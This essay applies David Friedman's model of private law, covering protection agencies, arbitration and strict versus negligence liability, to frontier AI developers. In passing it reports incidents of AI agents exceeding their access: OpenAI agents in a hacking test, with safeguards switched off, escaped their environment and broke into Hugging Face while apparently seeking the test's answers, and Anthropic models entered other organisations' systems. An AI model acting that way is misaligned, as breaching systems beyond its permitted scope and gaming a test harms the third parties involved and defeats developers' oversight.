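# Private AI safety standards enforced by insurers and arbitrators: what David Friedman's model of private law predicts

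## Private law and frontier AI: the question and the basic terms

The American economist David Friedman uses "private law" to mean law that firms make and sell. In most countries, a state writes the rules, judges disputes and enforces the rulings. Friedman has argued for half a century that competing companies could do all of this. People would buy enforcement of their rights much as they buy insurance, and the firms selling it would agree in advance on the judges and rules for disputes between their customers.

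Friedman had ordinary crimes and broken contracts in mind when he developed his model of private law. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a harder test. What does Friedman's model predict would happen if insurers, arbitrators and certifiers decided how safe those AI models had to be, with no public regulator over them?

### Friedman and his book

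Friedman, a son of the economist Milton Friedman, taught for many years at Santa Clara University's law school in California. He calls himself an "anarchist-anachronist-economist", according to *Embracing uncertainty*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology. (Ben Gil Friedman, who writes about AI liability, is a different person.) He set out his model in *The Machinery of Freedom*, published in 1973, with later editions in 1989 and 2014.

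Many libertarians start from natural rights, claims that people hold before any law exists, and reject the state because it violates them. Friedman argues mainly from consequences. His stated purpose in *The Machinery of Freedom* is to persuade the reader that a libertarian society would be "both free and attractive", and he defends even property by its results. People want different things and there isn't enough of everything, so there has to be some way to decide who uses a given thing, such as a car. People could fight over the car, but fighting is wasteful, and nobody can make plans that depend on a car that someone stronger may take.

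Friedman defends private law by its results, so it would count against his theory if his institutions let an AI developer take a risk with everyone's lives that hardly anyone would accept. Someone who defends private law on the basis of rights could concede that it would sometimes turn out badly and still keep the theory.

### The vocabulary, mostly from one railroad

*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* uses a toy example, which it tentatively credits to Friedman's book *Law's Order*. Sparks from a steam railroad's engine set fire to crops in a farmer's field beside the track. The farmer has no part in the railroad's bargain with its passengers, but bears some of the cost of the journey. This is a third-party effect, or "externality", which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the agreement that causes it.

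Under strict liability, the railroad pays for the crops it burns however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a spark guard costs $1,000 a year and prevents $5,000 worth of fires. Both rules give the railroad a reason to fit the guard, though negligence does so only if the court can work out that a reasonable railroad would have fitted one. The rules differ over fires that no reasonable guard would stop. The railroad pays for those under strict liability, so it has a reason to run fewer trains in a dry August, while under negligence the farmer bears the loss. Negligence also requires the judge to know what reasonable care looks like, which is difficult for a technology as young as frontier AI.

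Real law is less tidy than the railroad example. American courts once applied strict liability to badly designed products as well as badly made ones. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* traces the change in this approach to 1998, when the American Law Institute, a private body whose guidance judges often follow, recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. An AI model that behaves dangerously even though it was built exactly as its developer intended would presumably raise a question of design.

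Neither rule forbids trains, and a railroad whose journeys are worth more than the crops pays and keeps running. Liability can still close a business that is worth less than the damage it causes. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) expect this for some AI products and are content with that outcome. They think companies may be unable to run AI lawyers or doctors at a profit once they are liable for what the systems say.

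A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it. A levee protects every house behind it from flooding, including those whose owners refused to contribute. Each owner does best if only the neighbours pay, so a town that relies on voluntary contributions may end up with a levee that is too low, or with none.

The remaining terms name services that people already buy. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others. If a driver dents a stranger's car, for example, the driver's insurer pays for the repair. Certification is an outside body's statement that a product or firm meets a standard, such as the mark on a kettle showing that a testing laboratory found it safe. Arbitration is private judging by consent. A homeowner and a builder, for instance, might agree in their contract to let a particular arbitrator settle any dispute about the roof and to accept the ruling,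 whatever it is.

### With a state behind it, or without

Suppose the builder loses the arbitration and refuses to pay. Today the homeowner takes the private arbitrator's ruling to a public court, which uses the state's power to enforce it.

The pure version of private law works without that force. In Friedman's model, the main actors are protection agencies, private firms that enforce their customers' rights for a fee (his later texts call them "rights enforcement agencies"). These firms agree in advance on which arbitration agencies, or private courts, to use and what rules those courts will apply, because bargaining costs less than fighting. In the hybrid version, private bodies still write the rules and check compliance, but public courts, licences or insurance mandates back them.

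*The Machinery of Freedom* contains proposals of both sorts, which puzzled some early readers. One part recommends school vouchers, where the government pays and competing schools teach. Another describes a society with no government, and therefore no vouchers. In the preface to the second edition, Friedman explained that reforms like vouchers show how the first steps towards that more radical society might come about. Vouchers divide the work as a hybrid does, with the government supplying money or force and private organizations producing the service.

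Today's main proposals for AI are hybrids that rely on the state to different degrees. Compulsory liability insurance and government-licensed private verifiers rely on it heavily. The White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments that includes hiring outside auditors, relies on it less, though a government is still the other party.

The two versions are easy to confuse. If insurers make factories safer in a country with working courts, that is evidence for the hybrid, but it is much weaker evidence of what the same insurers would do if nobody could sue.

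### Who gets hurt

How much private rules can do about a harm depends largely on who suffers it, especially on whether that person could have made an agreement with the developer beforehand.

Some harm from AI falls on the developer's own customers. In 2026, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images. Because users already have a contract with OpenAI, the two sides could in principle have agreed in advance how much OpenAI would owe for a leak and who would decide a dispute about it. Much the same applies to users on a free plan, since the contract matters more than the fee.

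Other harm falls on an identifiable stranger. In the same run of incidents, unreleased models escaped the closed environments where AI companies kept them, and a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company. Hugging Face was a bystander, much like the farmer, but it is a single firm with lawyers and can identify who did the damage.

Another kind of harm affects very many people at once, up to catastrophe. No AI system is known to have done this, so the clearest example is a smallpox attack. After the attacks of September 2001, Friedman looked into smallpox and found that the United States held vaccine for only a small fraction of its population. In the 2002 draft of *Future Imperfect*, his book on technologies that might remake the world, he put the death rate in an unvaccinated population as high as thirty percent. He estimated that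 a terrorist with a sample of the virus could have killed hundreds of millions of people. The AI equivalent would be a model that guides a terrorist through steps they could not have managed alone. The victims would have had no dealings with the developer, and no company could pay for the loss.

### The public rules already in force

Governments already regulate frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employee whistleblowers. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce it. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. New York's RAISE Act,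 which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law and takes effect in January 2027. The two state laws may not survive in their present form, because a presidential order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

None of the three statutes requires a developer to carry liability insurance. California's law is already partly a hybrid, because the developer largely writes its own framework and the state can penalise the developer for breaking it.

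Ordinary liability law also applies, whether or not a legislature has mentioned AI. In June, Willison (2026) noted a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that accompany its search results. Schneier and Sanders think Google should be liable. A company that hired people to write those summaries would be responsible for their mistakes, and Schneier and Sanders see no reason to excuse it for using a machine. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies when one company trains a model and another deploys it.

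### What Friedman says about AI

Friedman was worried about AI well before most economists. The 2002 draft of *Future Imperfect*, published as a book in 2008, lists AI among the technologies that could end or transform the species within the lifetime of most of its readers. He took from the inventor Ray Kurzweil an estimate that computers would reach human intelligence in about thirty years. If computing power then kept doubling every year or two, he reckoned, machines would be something like a hundred times as smart as people after ten more years. "We are now chimpanzees", he wrote, and had better hope the new masters like us. The draft doesn't defend the step from faster hardware to greater intelligence, and it doesn't propose any institution to manage the danger. Friedman considers three ways the danger might be avoided: people merge with the machines, progress in computing stalls, or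 human minds turn out not to be software.

Friedman was still saying this in public when the book appeared. A 2008 post on the Cambridge Blog reprints part of a San Francisco Chronicle article in which he names three technologies that "could wipe out the species", including a malevolent AI. The reporter described him as certain that neither politics nor central planning would prevent a bad outcome.

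His later remarks address other questions. *Don't Let the Robots Distract You* (2018), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, is about AI systems that are themselves persons. He asks whether, if such a program copies itself, the copy owns half the property, whether the original's contracts bind the copy, and whether a programmer may build in obedience. He says that he has no answers to offer. In a line that one reader quotes from "Thoughts on AI Catastrophe", a post on his Substack, Friedman observes that an AI can learn from a mass of data what people say, but has no comparable record of what people do when they want to take over the world.

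The best source for Friedman's views on governing a dangerous technology is the draft's chapter on nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. The chapter considers a catastrophe in which a machine copies itself until it has consumed everything else. Friedman says he generally much prefers decentralised solutions, but he admits that central regulation looks a lot better than usual if a talented teenager could use the technology to end the world from a basement.

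Friedman replies that governments do most of the research into killing large numbers of people, so a government monopoly would put the technology in the most dangerous hands. He also describes smallpox as a centralised failure. Public health authorities decided the problem was solved, vaccination stopped, and nobody kept enough capacity to restart it quickly.

Much of the chapter's argument depends on how much nanotechnology costs. If it is cheap, Friedman thinks little short of a few dictatorships could keep it from anyone who wants it. Safety would then depend on defences, which he expects to attract far more private money than attacks because people will pay to stay alive. He acknowledges that this would not be enough if attacking were much easier than defending. If the technology is expensive, he expects only governments to cause a catastrophe deliberately, and he thinks any organisation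 big enough to cause one by accident is "probably well enough organized to take precautions".

Training a frontier model is expensive, so AI developers look more like the organisations in Friedman's expensive case. This comparison is an inference that Friedman does not make himself, and it does not support him on this point, because OpenAI is large and well organised and its agents still got into Hugging Face.

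Friedman does not seem to have applied his model of private law to AI developers. Neither the 2018 essay nor the draft's chapter on AI mentions an insurer, an arbitrator or a developer's liability, though the draft does describe private rules, backed by reputation, for anonymous online trade. We therefore have to derive any prediction about frontier developers from the premises of his model, and he may well disagree with the result.

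## How Friedman's market for law works

In Friedman's model, protection agencies buy judgments, and the legal codes behind them, from arbitration agencies. A customer therefore gets a body of law along with patrols and burglar alarms, and can switch agencies if the law is bad.

Friedman introduces the system with a burglary. He comes home to find his television gone, and his agency, Tannahelp, has a picture from its camera of Joe Bock carrying it out the door. Joe denies everything and has his own agency, Dawn Defense. Tannahelp could send six men to collect the television, and Dawn could send eight to stop them. But a fight would be expensive whoever won, and a cheaper rival would soon take both firms' customers. So the two agencies go to an arbitrator. If the arbitrator clears Joe, Tannahelp pays him and Dawn for their trouble. If not, Dawn stands aside while Tannahelp takes the television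 back.

Friedman calls this arrangement makeshift. Established agencies would expect such clashes and choose the arbitration agency in advance, when nobody yet knows who will accuse whom. A murderer on trial wants a lenient judge, but Friedman thinks most murderers would not choose to live under a law that let other people kill them. When agencies choose a court, they also choose the rules it applies, so firms would produce legal codes for profit, "just as books and bras are produced today".

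Every pair of agencies could in principle use a different code, but in *Anarchy and Efficient Law*, Friedman (1996) expects much less variety. Firms find it hard to write contracts when a term binds one agency's customers but not another's, so courts have a reason to adopt similar codes. Some customers would still want specialised law. People in a desert, for example, might need detailed water law, and their agency could insist on a court that had it. A court specialising in harm from AI models would be a similar example, though Friedman doesn't mention one.

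### Paying for the law one wants

Customers of different agencies sometimes want opposite laws. One agency's customers may want murderers executed while another's do not, yet a murder case between them needs a single rule. Friedman supposes that the first agency could charge its customers an extra $20,000 a year in total if it could guarantee a court that executes murderers. The second could charge an extra $40,000 if it could guarantee a court that does not. The second agency offers the first $30,000 a year to accept a court without the death penalty, and the first agrees.

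The second agency raises its rates by $35,000 and keeps $5,000 after making the payment. Its customers pay $35,000 for something worth $40,000 to them. The first agency passes on $25,000 of the payment in lower rates and also keeps $5,000. Its customers save $25,000 but lose a rule worth $20,000 to them. Each agency and each group of customers is $5,000 better off. The four gains add up to $20,000, the difference between the two sides' valuations.

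The payment need not be in cash. One agency might cover court costs or give way on some other rule. Friedman suggests that if both sides felt equally strongly, they might pick one court of each kind and assign cases to them at random.

In Friedman's market, the law depends on how much people would pay for it, not on how many people want it. He uses heroin as an example. By his estimate, American addicts paid over $2 billion a year for the drug, nearly all of it because the drug was illegal, so they would pay about that much to make it legal. Most places have few addicts, so a local ban there would meet little resistance. New York, by his figures, had 100,000 addicts and 8 million other residents, who would each have to pay more than $100 a year to keep the ban. He predicted that private law would make heroin legal in New York and illegal in most other places.

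In Friedman's model, people bid for laws indirectly, because they will pay an agency more if it does better at getting them the law they want. Murder stays illegal because staying alive is worth more to the victim than the killing is worth to the murderer.

### The same bargain over AI liability

The figures in this example are invented. One protection agency represents the frontier developers. Other agencies represent the bystanders, meaning everyone the developers' models might harm, and for simplicity these agencies negotiate as one. The two sides are bargaining over whether developers should be strictly liable for harm or liable only when they are negligent.

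Suppose that under negligence the models do $40 million of harm a year that no court would blame on carelessness, so the bystanders bear all of it. Strict liability would make the developers pay for the harm, so they would hold some models back for longer testing. The delay would cost them $10 million a year and cut the harm to $15 million, which they would pay in damages. Strict liability is therefore worth $40 million a year to the bystanders' agencies and costs the developers' agency $25 million.

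If negligence is the existing rule, the bystanders' agencies can buy strict liability for any sum between $25 million and $40 million. At $32.5 million, each side gains $7.5 million. If strict liability is the existing rule, the developers would have to offer at least $40 million to escape it. Escaping is worth only $25 million to them, so the rule stays and nobody pays. If bargaining costs nothing, the agencies end up with the same rule from either starting point, a point that *David Friedman's Model of Privatized Justice* (Sterpan, 2011) makes about the death penalty.

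The deal is worthwhile because $10 million of delay prevents $25 million of harm. The damages only move money from one side to the other. But if strict liability also cost the developers $20 million a year in extra legal fees, they would be willing to pay up to $45 million to avoid it, and the agencies would settle on negligence.

Two agencies can agree to different rules depending on whose customer is complaining. In *The God of the Machinery*, a review of the 1973 edition of Friedman's book for Reason, the philosopher Eric Mack pointed out that the agencies could send complaints by A's customers against B's to one court, and complaints by B's customers against A's to another. Developers could therefore accept strict liability towards bystanders without bystanders being strictly liable to them.

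### The argument for efficient law

Economists call a rule efficient if no change to it would be worth more to the winners than it cost the losers, measured by what each would pay. Judge Richard Posner argued that much of the law made by English and American judges is efficient, but he did not convincingly explain why judges would produce efficient law. Friedman's *Anarchy and Efficient Law* offers a mechanism that would produce it, but in a legal system that nobody can observe.

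The mechanism is the one in the examples. If a change in the rules would help both agencies' customers, both agencies have a reason to adopt it. If it would help one side by more than it hurt the other, the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Agencies should therefore keep making changes until no worthwhile ones remain. Friedman doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs four:

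1. Agencies represent their customers, because an agency can charge more when its customers get law that they value.
2. Bargaining is cheap enough that agencies don't abandon worthwhile deals.
3. Side payments are possible, in money or in concessions on other rules.
4. The rule affects only the customers of the agencies that agree to it.

If all of these held for AI, a public regulator would have little to add. Developers would take only the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevented. Some models would still hurt people, but those people would have accepted the risk, through their agencies, for a price. Developers would not release a model that threatened more harm than it was worth, for the same reason that murder would stay illegal. The agencies could also bargain over terms other than damages, such as a right to inspect a model or a waiting period before its release.

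This is an inference from the model, and Friedman might not accept it. It also concerns only totals, so an efficient rule can still leave the bystanders paying $32.5 million a year for protection they would have had for free under a different starting rule.

### Why competition doesn't set the price

Competition gives protection agencies and courts some reason to serve their customers well, because customers can leave a bad agency and agencies can leave a slow or crooked court. But two agencies bargaining over a rule between them cannot turn to anyone else. If an agency representing bystanders wants OpenAI to accept strict liability, only OpenAI can consent, and getting Anthropic's consent does not make OpenAI's any less useful. Economists call this a bilateral monopoly, a market with only one possible seller and one possible buyer.

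Friedman therefore gives up the textbook proof that competitive markets are efficient, which assumes many sellers of the same thing. A seller of consent who charged everybody the same price would set it above what consenting cost him, and some worthwhile deals would fall through. Friedman relies instead on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain freely and at no cost will find the arrangement worth most to them jointly. Coase's argument doesn't determine how they will divide the gain. In the AI example, the theory gives no reason to expect $32.5 million rather than $26 million or $39 million.

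Friedman gives two reasons to think that the haggling would stay manageable. First, many rules are symmetrical. Anyone might be the plaintiff or the defendant in the next accident, so most people would prefer the more efficient rule. Second, when a rule is lopsided, the people it favors pay for it through prices. If clients can easily win malpractice suits against their lawyers, lawyers will charge more. Sterpan gives the example of a landlord who obtains the right to evict at short notice but has to accept a lower rent.

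Neither reason fits frontier AI well. A frontier model may harm a hospital, but the hospital is unlikely ever to train a model that harms the developer, so neither can expect to be in the other's position. And the bystander pays the developer nothing, so there is no price to adjust. By Friedman's reasoning, AI liability therefore looks like one of the harder subjects for his agencies to agree on.

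### Where the bargaining starts

The economist James Buchanan raised the problem of the starting point in a 1974 review of *The Machinery of Freedom*, and *Anarchy and Efficient Law* treats it as a serious problem. Two agencies that have never reached an agreement have no law between them, so they must resort to force or improvise talks to avoid it. Either can threaten to reject every arbitrator, knowing that the other would prefer a fairly bad set of rules to none. But if they fail to agree, both may lose customers to agencies that have agreed.

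Friedman compares bargaining between agencies to wage negotiations and to borders between countries. No good theory predicts the terms, yet most unionised firms avoid long strikes and most neighbouring countries are usually at peace. Borders don't move every time one country gets a little richer. He expects the first settlement between agencies to be just as stable, because nobody would want to deal with a firm that kept reopening settled terms.

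A settlement that is hard to change can also be unjust. Friedman imagines private law beginning in the American South in the 1840s. He takes freedom for the slaves to be the efficient result, but even if bargaining eventually led to it, they would presumably get it on very bad terms.

Friedman thinks that if private law grew out of a state's legal system, the agencies might well begin with the state's rules. People who badly need to agree tend to settle on whatever option stands out, and existing law is familiar and already covers most questions. For American AI developers, the familiar rule on dangerous designs is now closer to negligence. If Friedman is right about this, bystanders who wanted a different rule would have to pay for it.

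The starting point can also affect which rule survives. Sterpan observes that if force settled the first rules and correcting them is expensive, the whole legal system may inherit their mistakes. In the AI example, strict liability creates a gain of $15 million a year. If the agencies had to spend $20 million a year negotiating and policing a deal to adopt it, they would keep negligence, the worse rule. If they had started with strict liability, they would have had the better rule without bargaining.

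Sterpan is hopeful that private law would eventually correct such mistakes. A bad rule keeps producing lawsuits, and the people it hurts have more at stake than the people it helps, so they should be willing to spend more fighting it. He acknowledges that this assumes they have the money.

An Econlib post of July 2008 suggested adding a higher court that would decide whenever two agencies failed to agree. Friedman replied in the comments that this would remove one of the main advantages of his system. His arbitration agencies compete for business, so they have to offer rules that customers want to live under, and a court above them all would not face that pressure. In the hybrid version, the public courts fill this role. A developer who refused to bargain would face public law instead of a fight, which makes threats less important. But Friedman's reason for expecting efficient rules wouldn't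 extend to the rules those courts applied.

### Friedman's limits and his critics' objections

*Anarchy and Efficient Law* predicts only "tendencies towards efficiency". Friedman expects the market to adopt a change that helps almost everyone, but to get the answer wrong at least occasionally when a change greatly helps some people and greatly hurts others. Liability for frontier AI is that sort of change. He also expects private law to fall short wherever a rule has large effects on outsiders, as with pollution.

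Friedman defends private law by comparing it with law made by politics. In a later post, *My Response to David Osterfeld*, he concedes that private law might turn out to be illiberal, but says he knows of no comparable argument that political law will be either efficient or free. It is fair to ask anyone who prefers a regulator for such an argument, though asking for one doesn't support Friedman's own premises.

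Agencies represent their customers only roughly, because an agency cannot charge each customer what a rule is worth to that person. A customer who would pay $500 a year for protection from AI and one who would pay $5 may well have the same subscription, and the agency cannot collect the difference. Agencies might also collude against their customers, an objection Sterpan takes from the economist Tyler Cowen.

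Customers also have to be able to recognise a good agency. They can do this for burglary by comparing how much each agency's customers lose. Friedman says that an agency whose customers lose $10 a year more to thieves than a competitor's has to charge at least $10 a year less. Nobody can compare agencies this way for a kind of AI accident that has not happened yet.

Mack objects in Reason that bargaining rewards bluffing. Suppose a puritanical agency that wants heroin banned also demands a ban on alcohol. The other side can't tell whether the new demand is serious, so it may pay the agency to drop it, or invent an outrageous demand of its own to trade away. In the AI example, the developers' agency has an incentive to say that strict liability would cost it $39 million, not $25 million. If it says $41 million and the bystanders believe it, the deal collapses and both sides lose.

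Friedman's evidence on the other side comes from lawsuits. When one insurer's customer injures another's, the two insurers can settle cheaply or fight expensively in court, and they know they will deal with each other again. *Anarchy and Efficient Law* cites one study in which fewer than 10% of medical malpractice claims went to trial, and another in which 95% of the product liability claims that claimants didn't drop were settled. These figures are encouraging, but the parties were settling individual disputes under existing rules, and they could go to a public court if talks failed. Protection agencies would have to agree on what the rules are.

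The ranchers of Shasta County, California, are closer to the example Friedman needs. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that they ignored the state's law on stray cattle and followed their own code. A rancher whose animal wandered was supposed to apologise, fetch it, and make good any serious damage. Neighbours gossiped about those who didn't, and in extreme cases hurt their animals. Friedman treats this as a simple market for law in which everyone is his own protection agency. But Ellickson's thesis is about close-knit groups. The handful of frontier developers might count as one, but it would not include the millions of strangers their models could affect.

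AI might make bargaining cheaper. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents that search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf, predicts that they will reduce transaction costs dramatically. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, imagines that negotiations that now cost $10,000 in legal fees could cost pennies. Krier also suggests a way to discourage bluffing. Homeowners facing a developer would each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software would turn the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Anyone who exaggerated their minimum would risk losing the deal.

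*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) offers some evidence on how well AI models bargain. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 9,840 supply contracts in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller did. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible joint gains, but they took about three rounds, where ideal players would need 1.25 on average. When Liang and Xu counted the losses from delay, these came to between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

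This supports the premise that transaction costs are low, at least between two parties, but how the gains were split depended heavily on the model. When copies of the same model negotiated, buyers took an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's. When a stronger and a weaker model from the same company negotiated, the stronger one tended to take the larger share. A frontier developer would presumably use its best model to negotiate its own liability, while the bystanders' agencies might have to rent theirs from a competitor or from the developer itself.

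Having both sides disclose what a deal is worth to them would not reliably solve the bluffing problem either. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) had models haggle over a price, and scored an even split as 1 and a failure to agree as 0. In one condition, the models knew only whether any price would suit both sides. In another, they knew exactly what the good was worth to each side. Knowing the exact values raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 0.71 to 0.83 but cut that of xAI's Grok 4.7 from 0.71 to 0.17, because some models concentrated on winning a larger share. Neither experiment involved a legal rule, let alone one covering millions of people.

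Sterpan points out that Friedman's model assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone and that people can afford to pay what a rule is worth to them. Mack makes the related complaint that customers can escape a law they dislike only if they belong to a group with something to offer in exchange, so the weak fare about as badly as they do in ordinary interest-group politics.

Friedman concedes that richer people would get better protection, as they do now, but he thinks the poor would still gain. He put American spending on police and courts at about $40 a person per year and expected private firms to provide the same quality for $20, which many poor people would gladly pay for protection that worked. Sterpan reports that he has also argued that differences in how much a dollar matters to people average out when there are rich and poor on both sides of a rule. That may well be true of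 a rule about car accidents. With AI liability, a few very valuable companies and their investors are on one side and nearly everyone else is on the other, so the differences probably wouldn't average out.

Limited money also undermines the claim that bargaining leads to the same rule from any starting point. Suppose the bystanders would demand $40 million to give up strict liability but could raise only $20 million to buy it. If strict liability is the existing rule, it stays in place because the developers' $25 million is too little to remove it. Negligence also stays if it comes first, since the bystanders' $20 million is too little to replace it.

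Krier accepts that this is true of AI-assisted bargaining. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs the cash, and people commonly ask far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Krier therefore calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics, which makes his scheme a hybrid. A purely private system has no democratic politics, so bystanders who could not afford a better rule would be left with whatever rule the agencies first agreed on or inherited from the state they replaced.

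## Arbitration between parties with and without a contract

An arbitrator can decide who is right but, as Friedman puts it, "has no police force" to make the loser pay. The winner collects only if the loser pays voluntarily or someone else forces him to.

Public courts now enforce arbitration in most countries. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce written agreements to arbitrate. The winner can ask a court to turn the arbitrator's ruling into an ordinary judgment, and the state can then seize the loser's money. The judge does not rehear the case and can throw out the ruling only on narrow grounds, such as bribery or a decision on an issue the parties never submitted. The New York Convention of 1958 extends much of this across borders. More than 170 countries have joined it, so a French company that wins an arbitration in Paris against an American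 AI developer can normally collect in California.

The pure version of private law would have no courts to enforce arbitration. Friedman points out that such enforcement is fairly recent, and that merchants used arbitration without it for a long time. A firm that lost would pay the award to protect its reputation. If it refused, it would struggle to find anyone willing to sign another contract with an arbitration clause, since the other party would expect it to accept only the rulings it won.

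### When reputation has been enough

Friedman (2000), in *Contracts in Cyberspace*, uses a department store to show how reputation can enforce a contract. Suing over the refund for a jacket would never be worthwhile for a customer, but the store takes the jacket back anyway because it wants that customer and others to keep trusting its guarantee.

Diamond dealing is a harder test, because the sums are large and the goods fit in a pocket. Dealers often sell to each other on credit, and a dishonest buyer could take the stones abroad before a court acted. Richman (2006), in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, studied New York's Jewish diamond merchants, who enforce these credit sales largely among themselves. The trade's arbitrators keep a ruling secret as long as the loser pays promptly. If he doesn't pay, they publicise the broken promise, and other dealers have good reason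 to stop giving him credit.

Publicity alone would not restrain a dealer who was about to retire. According to Richman, merchants hope to leave their children a place in the trade, so they have a reason to be honest up to their last sale. Many also belong to close religious communities, where a cheat would lose much more than business.

Reputation works here because the loser wants to keep dealing with people who will hear what he did, and that future business is worth more to him than the debt. The arbitrator mainly provides information. Other dealers don't have to work out who lied about a parcel of stones, because someone they trust has already done so.

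These conditions can disappear. In a later paper, *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, Richman reports that trust among diamond merchants has eroded, along with their confidence in the industry's arbitration. This suggests that the arbitration depended on trust at least as much as it created trust. By contrast, the private legal system of American cotton merchants dates from the mid-1800s and has survived years of volatile prices and large changes in public law.

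Like diamond and cotton merchants, frontier developers, chip makers and cloud companies deal with each other repeatedly and hear about each other's conduct. Arbitration backed by reputation could plausibly settle many of their commercial disputes. But the merchants use arbitration to protect themselves from each other, and everyone who might be cheated is already in the trade.

### The dented car

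Friedman admits that arbitration alone offers "no solution for the man whose car is dented by a careless driver". The two have no contract, so they never chose an arbitrator. After the accident the driver has no reason to accept one, because he pays nothing unless an arbitrator rules against him.

Friedman's remedy is for protection agencies to agree on an arbitrator in advance. The careless driver accepted that arbitrator when he signed up with his agency, and he can't back out later because the agency has already promised not to defend him against the ruling.

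Similarly, many American car insurers have signed a standing agreement to send their disputes over who pays for a collision to a non-profit arbitration body. This is good evidence that Friedman's remedy can work for small, frequent accidents between strangers. It supports the hybrid version, though, because nearly every American state requires drivers to carry insurance, and an injured driver can still go to court.

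### What the developers' own clauses cover

AI developers' terms of service already specify where disputes will be resolved. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers required arbitration for most disputes and ruled out group lawsuits, though new customers had 30 days to opt out. Google's and Anthropic's consumer terms required disputes to be heard in California courts. Developers revise these terms often. Whatever forum the terms name, they bind only the developer and the account holder.

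Under such a clause, an American ChatGPT user whose images leaked in 2026 and who had not opted out would probably have to bring the claim alone, before an arbitrator, under terms that OpenAI wrote. In Friedman's model, an agency would have bargained over those terms on the user's behalf. In practice, a user who dislikes the terms can switch to a competitor, which puts some pressure on OpenAI, but probably few people choose a chatbot based on its dispute clause.

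Somebody who never opened an account with an AI developer hasn't agreed to its arbitration clause. If the developer's AI agent breaks into that person's computer, neither the developer nor the victim can use the clause to make the other arbitrate.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 came from a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, which OpenAI was running with some safeguards switched off. They were apparently looking for the test's answers.

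On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials its services use. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside specialists and informed law enforcement. It did not yet know who had attacked it.

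OpenAI came forward five days later. In an update to its statement, OpenAI (2026) said its models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident. The AI Incident Database lists a report in which an executive says an OpenAI agent compromised a customer of a second technology firm, and this may be one of those four cases.

In their public accounts, the companies mention no agreement about who would judge such a break-in. OpenAI has published models on Hugging Face's site, so it presumably accepted the site's ordinary terms, but neither company seems to have relied on them.

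Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the full records of what its agents did and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither request, though it had helped with Hugging Face's investigation and admitted the company to a programme that gives defenders access to its models for security work. In August OpenAI published its own technical report.

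Delangue has said he does not plan to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The two companies don't appear to have announced any settlement.

*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, filed a complaint against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. The non-profit wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and is not asking for damages. It argues that it has a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

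### What private law would have needed

Friedman has not discussed the case, so the following applies his model by inference.

In the pure version, Hugging Face and OpenAI would each have needed a protection agency, and the two agencies would have needed an agreement about harm done by AI agents. The owners of the four other accounts would have needed the same, as would the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered in separate incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) write in *AI Gone Rogue* that two of those three had not noticed anything until Anthropic reviewed its own records. Victims can't take a claim to an arbitrator if they don't know they have one, so the agencies' agreements would also have had to require developers to report such incidents.

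The agreement would also have had to specify the liability rule. Under strict liability, the arbitrator would only have to work out what the break-in cost. The $100 million Delangue asked for doesn't measure that cost, because it was meant to pay for new defences rather than cover his company's losses.

Under negligence, the parties would have more to argue about. OpenAI could point out that it ran the test in an isolated environment and that its models escaped through a flaw nobody had known about. Hugging Face could reply that OpenAI had switched off safeguards. It could also cite OpenAI's own technical report, which, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), shows that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

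To decide between them, the arbitrator would need the agents' records, which OpenAI held. American law lets an arbitrator summon documents, and courts can enforce the summons. A private arbitrator with no state behind him would have to rely on the agencies having agreed in advance to hand over such records.

Suppose Hugging Face won an arbitration against OpenAI and OpenAI refused to pay. When a diamond dealer ignores a ruling, every other dealer learns that he might do the same to them. A ChatGPT subscriber would learn much less from OpenAI's unpaid debt, because OpenAI could still treat its own customers well. I therefore expect the threat of losing reputation to be weaker for OpenAI than for a diamond dealer.

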